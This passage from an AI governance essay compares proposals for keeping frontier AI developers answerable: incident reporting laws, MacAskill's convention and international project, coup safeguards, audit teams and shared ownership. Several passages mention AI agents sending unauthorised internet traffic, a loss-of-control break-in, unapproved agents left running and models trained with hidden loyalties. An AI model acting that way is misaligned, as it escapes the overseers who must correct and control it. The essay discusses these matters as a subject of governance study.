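Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date for the New York act. The EU law goes furthest, because the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. That power does not cover models that a company keeps for itself, and a controller would have good reason to keep his best systems private.

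If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to the Australian government within 72 hours of recording it, the government would have known by about mid-August, four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to find the breach, because a duty to report begins only when someone notices the incident. Audits could shorten that delay if auditors can check whether a company's monitoring works.

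Definitions can also weaken these duties. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify on that ground. The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's value in May 2026. A fine that small hardly counts in the deterrence condition, so the law relies mostly on publicity and on what other reviewers do with the reports.

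The state laws could also be struck down or overridden before they take effect. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override them by statute, though the new Democratic majority can prevent that by not passing a bill. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and AI systems may be far more capable by then.

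## Designs meant to keep an AI project answerable to later bodies

Most of the laws described so far reach AI developers only after something has gone wrong. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI rules which found that regulators concentrate on the late stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring. By then the effects of earlier design choices are hard to undo. Other writers have therefore proposed arrangements to set up before anyone builds AGI. Some proposals would keep the largest decisions open until other bodies can take part. Others would equip the reviewers, preserve a record of what the developers did, or make the developers' powers easy to take back. Hardly any of these arrangements exist yet, so the best available test is to ask how a determined controller would get around each one.

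### A convention before the decisive step

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, so much that years of progress happen within months. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that governments settle in advance how to recognise its start. A panel of leading experts would decide whether it had started, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would promise beforehand to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once the panel declared that the explosion had started, and would host an international convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

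The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that little existing law covers, including limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and the protection of democracy once a government no longer needs human soldiers or police.

The threshold has to come late enough that AI can help the delegates with their work and politicians believe the danger is near. It also has to come before one country is far ahead, while others can still threaten to withhold essential equipment.

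MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say. He compares his planned convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the Americans wrote almost entirely. The plan assumes that the leading country is well over a month ahead and that the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If it took weeks, which he thinks very unlikely, the delegates would arrive too late. He considers passing detailed rules now the most compelling alternative, but expects planning a convention would encourage governments to do some of that work early.

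A controller could defeat the convention by keeping the panel from declaring the threshold crossed. He could appoint sympathetic experts, leave seats empty, or show the panel only older systems while his staff used better ones. The US House of Representatives avoided a vote on emergency tariffs by ruling that calendar days did not count, and a benchmark threshold leaves more room for such rulings. It would help to have the pause begin automatically when certain published measures reached a set level, unless the panel voted that the alarm was false. A deadlocked or empty panel then could not block the pause. However, false alarms would become more common, and each would make the next pause harder to defend.

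The treaties could also be worthless, because the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the delegates might agree to move further AI development into an international project.

### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes MacAskill's preferred version of such a project. He takes as his model Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that the United States dominated, and in 1973 a permanent agreement that gave the United States less power replaced it.

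The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because the chip industry depends on them. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. MacAskill thinks the United States might agree in order to share costs and secure its supply of chips, or because the other countries threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment.

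Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that kept to the rules 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

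The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States would need fewer than 15 more points from others. It might need no extra points if companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale and their non-voting shares were left out of the count, because it would then hold 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. The proposal describes the American share as 52 per cent of the votes, so this is probably not the intention, but a treaty would have to rule it out. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

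Physical safeguards therefore matter more than the voting rules. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. An American controller would first try to disable the switches on his own territory. He might also copy the model while it was running, because it has to be decrypted inside the chips.

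The treaty is temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for missing that deadline. If the interim rules continued, the country with 52 per cent of the votes would have no reason to hurry. If the treaty lapsed, so would the limits on that country. A better default might be to halt the project's own training runs until the members agreed, since this would put the most pressure on the largest shareholder.

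### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes ways to keep others able to notice and resist an attempt to seize power. Developers would write rules against assisting a coup into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Governments would bar officials from using state AI for party purposes and ensure that no one person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

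Some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security work when seen individually. The report therefore recommends that companies log how people use their systems and look for patterns across many sessions. This review may come too late for military AI, where a single wrong response could do the harm. The report advises against deploying AI in the military until it is much more robust.

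Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and their success would depend heavily on what they could access. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could not search OpenAI's training data.

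A simpler measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store copies in several places. Anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model. The other copies would remain even if a controller deleted his own logs. But a fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone put into the model during training.

Forethought also proposes sharing capable AI systems according to the dangers they pose. Tools for political strategy would go to all political parties, and usually to the public, while hacking tools would go first to defenders of critical systems. Employees and auditors would share access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it alone to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. Several government bodies would oversee military systems.

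The armed forces would also buy AI from several suppliers. The benefit depends on what the other suppliers' systems do during a coup. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of secretly serving a controller.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all serve him | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 19% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 40% |

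If a coup leader needs every supplier's systems, adding a second supplier reduces the danger twentyfold. But the same report argues that a small part of an army can be enough if the rest stays out of the way. If one supplier's systems could carry out the coup while the others did nothing, each extra supplier would make a coup more likely. Having several suppliers protects a country only if each supplier's systems would actively resist an unlawful attack by the others, which is much harder to design and test.

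According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but he could not remove all of them alone, for instance where the supplier enforces its terms of service by technical means. The report's second argument is that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. This argument is stronger for leaders who have not yet started than for one who has already dismissed the auditors.

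### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The coups report also recommends that AI systems refuse unlawful orders, which would stop a controller from using armed systems to remove his reviewers. This safeguard depends on successful alignment and on the law being clear when the order arrives.

On the night President Yoon declared martial law, an AI police force would have had to judge within minutes whether his decree was valid, a question that took South Korea's Constitutional Court four months to decide. A narrower rule, such as never preventing lawmakers from entering parliament, would have been enough and would not have required judging the decree. The dispute over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal is harder because two groups claim to be its lawful leaders and both cite court decisions. An AI guarding the building would have to decide which group to let in.

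Law-following systems would also do harm if the law were bad. After India's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not challenge their detention, a system that followed the law would have kept guarding them. A controller could therefore capture the courts or amend the constitution before giving his orders. Hungary's 17th amendment removed a president within the written rules, and a law-following system would have had no grounds to object.

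One response is to train systems to refuse certain acts whatever later laws permit, such as arresting legislators or serving a president after his term ends. This would protect the reviewers even from a captured court. But it would also give the people who write the list of acts power over every later parliament, which is a form of entrenchment. The list would have to be short, public and open to change by a slow procedure, like the ones for amending the Nordic constitutions.

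Another response is to have the systems do nothing when the law is in dispute. This helps a controller who has a few loyal units and only needs the rest to stand aside. He could also retrain the systems. Technical staff routinely adjust models after training, so an unlawful adjustment could pass as ordinary work unless auditors compared the adjusted model with a stored fingerprint.

### Audit teams inside a government project

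In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the United States could more safely run a government AGI project that is mostly secret, without judging whether the project should exist. She proposes two teams that would produce a record independent of the people building the systems. An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and look for gaps in them. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. This team would be separate from the managers because having to decide whether to continue may bias their estimates of the danger.

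The audit team could work under a special inspector general, who has legal power to obtain records and subpoena evidence. Inspectors general already report to Congress twice a year, and most of what they report becomes public. Staff could raise technical dissent through a channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel outside the employee's chain of command hears the case. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

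Congress would also create a civilian board of technical experts. The developers would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a new model, before using it inside the project and before giving it wider access, so the project would stop if the board failed to agree. She suggests modeling appointments on those to the board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If approval took four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party.

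A president who wanted to escape this board could dismiss its members, as the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling allows at expert agencies. Inspectors general are no safer from dismissal. Trump fired about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate those who had sued.

The remaining protection would be the record, if copies reached Congress before the dismissals. But the reports would leave out classified material, which in a secret project could be nearly everything important. Hastings-Woodhouse's paper does not cover the danger of concentrated power, so her design is better suited to a government that fears an accident than to one whose leader is trying to concentrate power.

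### Evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators will not have to wait for an incident and then negotiate a visit, as the METR and Redwood researchers did after the Hugging Face break-in.

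Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reply that the arrangement lacks three things that make bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, the supervisor can move through known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw a licence. As of October, they knew of no AI company that had explained who outside it could stop anything. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the comparison themselves.

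One proposal would pay evaluators from a fund that all the companies contribute to and an independent body manages. A contract would let the evaluators stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why the review time matters. Its engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

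Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company might withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad if it faced a stop that could set its work back years. They see the contract as a way to build expertise until a law replaces it. Legal powers also fail if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

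The White House accord is weaker than such a contract because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed that the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

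The accord's advantage is that six firms, several of them direct rivals, signed at the same time, so none faces the disadvantage of going first. An auditor could also create evidence that a court or Congress might later demand. But a company that found the audit inconvenient could ignore the accord, and the president could choose an overseer who did not object. If the president were the one with concentrated control, the accord would not restrain him at all.

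### Authority that expires

Sunset clauses could also apply to AI systems that make decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The survey is rough evidence, but it suggests that many organisations do not know which agents they would have to switch off.

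Expiry dates work only if renewal remains a real decision. An organisation with 10,000 agents on one-year terms would have to decide about 40 renewals every working day. Staff would soon approve them in batches or let another AI approve them. A sensible rule would reserve short terms and separate votes for the few systems that exercise public power, such as those that control weapons, run elections or decide who goes to prison.

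A controller would try to get the power to renew the project himself, as presidents have for national emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. He could also dismiss the people who used to do the work, so a legislature would need to keep a trained human staff, or a second system from another supplier, to be able to refuse renewal. Either would cost money every year, even if the legislature never used it.

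### Spreading the ownership

Existing law might restrain an AGI developer better than new institutions would. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government could still regulate the companies, block a product or halt development, but would commit not to seize them. Bostrom thinks company and property laws may hold up better under pressure than rules invented for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend those laws.

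Under this plan, the company and the government would each have power to resist the other. Companies could place some of their data centres abroad and give foreign governments keys that keep the American ones running. In Bostrom's example, the machines work only while enough countries keep sending a signed message. No country could stop them alone, but two-thirds together could. In MacAskill's project, by contrast, the kill switches might let one founding government stop the machines and demand something in return.

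However, shareholders may have little control. Bostrom gives an example of three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If a founder held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founder would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he says voting power should ideally be spread widely. But many founders have kept shares with extra votes, and a controller inside the company would want them.

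Protecting property also constrains later reviewers. A treaty that stops a president from seizing an AI company would also stop his successor from breaking it up, even if its chief executive had used it to rig an election. Musk's suit against OpenAI already raised the problem of innocent investors, and worldwide ownership would add millions more. Bostrom accepts that regulators may be unable to keep up with very rapid progress, and that much would then depend on the people in key positions. He offers the model for the period before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and expects governance to need fundamental change after that, but the model could make that change harder.

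### One project or several

These designs differ most on whether a country or alliance should have one AGI project under strong rules or several that compete. The case for a single project is that reviewers need time, and a developer with close rivals cannot wait for a parliament or court without risking its lead. In Forethought's proposal, even a short monopoly is valuable because the project could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single standard for when to stop, whereas companies weaken their standards when a less cautious rival overtakes them. If a race led someone to lose control of a very capable system, later review might never happen. Governments sharing a project would also distrust one another and so insist on checks.

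Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) presents the case for having several projects. A single project would have more power than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so reviewers might have only weaker ones. It would also probably work more closely with the government. Its founders could write rules against all this, but a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can shut down a rival project that resists.

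This view has some historical support. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July 2026 break-in. The Manhattan Project was a single secret programme that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about. Bostrom points out that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Such secrecy prevents a successor from reviewing a project until he learns that it exists.

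Opponents of a single AI project are less certain than their arguments suggest. Forethought's 2024 note concludes that centralising is probably harmful but calls this very uncertain. A single project might prompt China to speed up, which would prevent the expected lead. It might also be harder to steal from, but it would attract more determined thieves. In a later Forethought piece, MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project, though he worries about concentrated power and bureaucracy. The two positions are fairly close, since he rejects a purely American project largely because of the risk of dictatorship. Bostrom does not choose between one company and many.

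Much depends on the size of the lead. A project twelve months ahead could wait almost a year for its reviewers and still be first, but it would also have much better AI than anyone who tried to stop it. For leads of different sizes, this table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks could be, extending the earlier calculation.

| Lead over the nearest rival | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every month |
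|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4,096 |

When competitors are three months apart, reviewers have tools nearly as good as the controller's at the slower pace of AI progress, but far worse ones at the faster pace. Competition therefore protects reviewers much less at the faster pace. A pause would be more useful then, but reviewers would have less power to insist on one.

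A single AI project is better for later review bodies than several regulated ones only if someone outside it can still force it to stop. Kill switches, signed messages and the supply of chips are meant to provide this power. Rules that the project administers do not provide it. If the outside controls are missing or untested, several regulated projects leave a later parliament or court more able to act, because at least one capable developer does not answer to the actor who has concentrated control.

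Keeping several projects is also easier to reverse than merging them, because a government can merge them later, while splitting up a single dominant project may need that project's consent. This favours keeping several until the outside controls have passed a test. Waiting could make it harder to fund a cautious project, however. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. By then, governments that wanted to fund much larger runs so that their project could go slowly might be unable to get political support for the spending.
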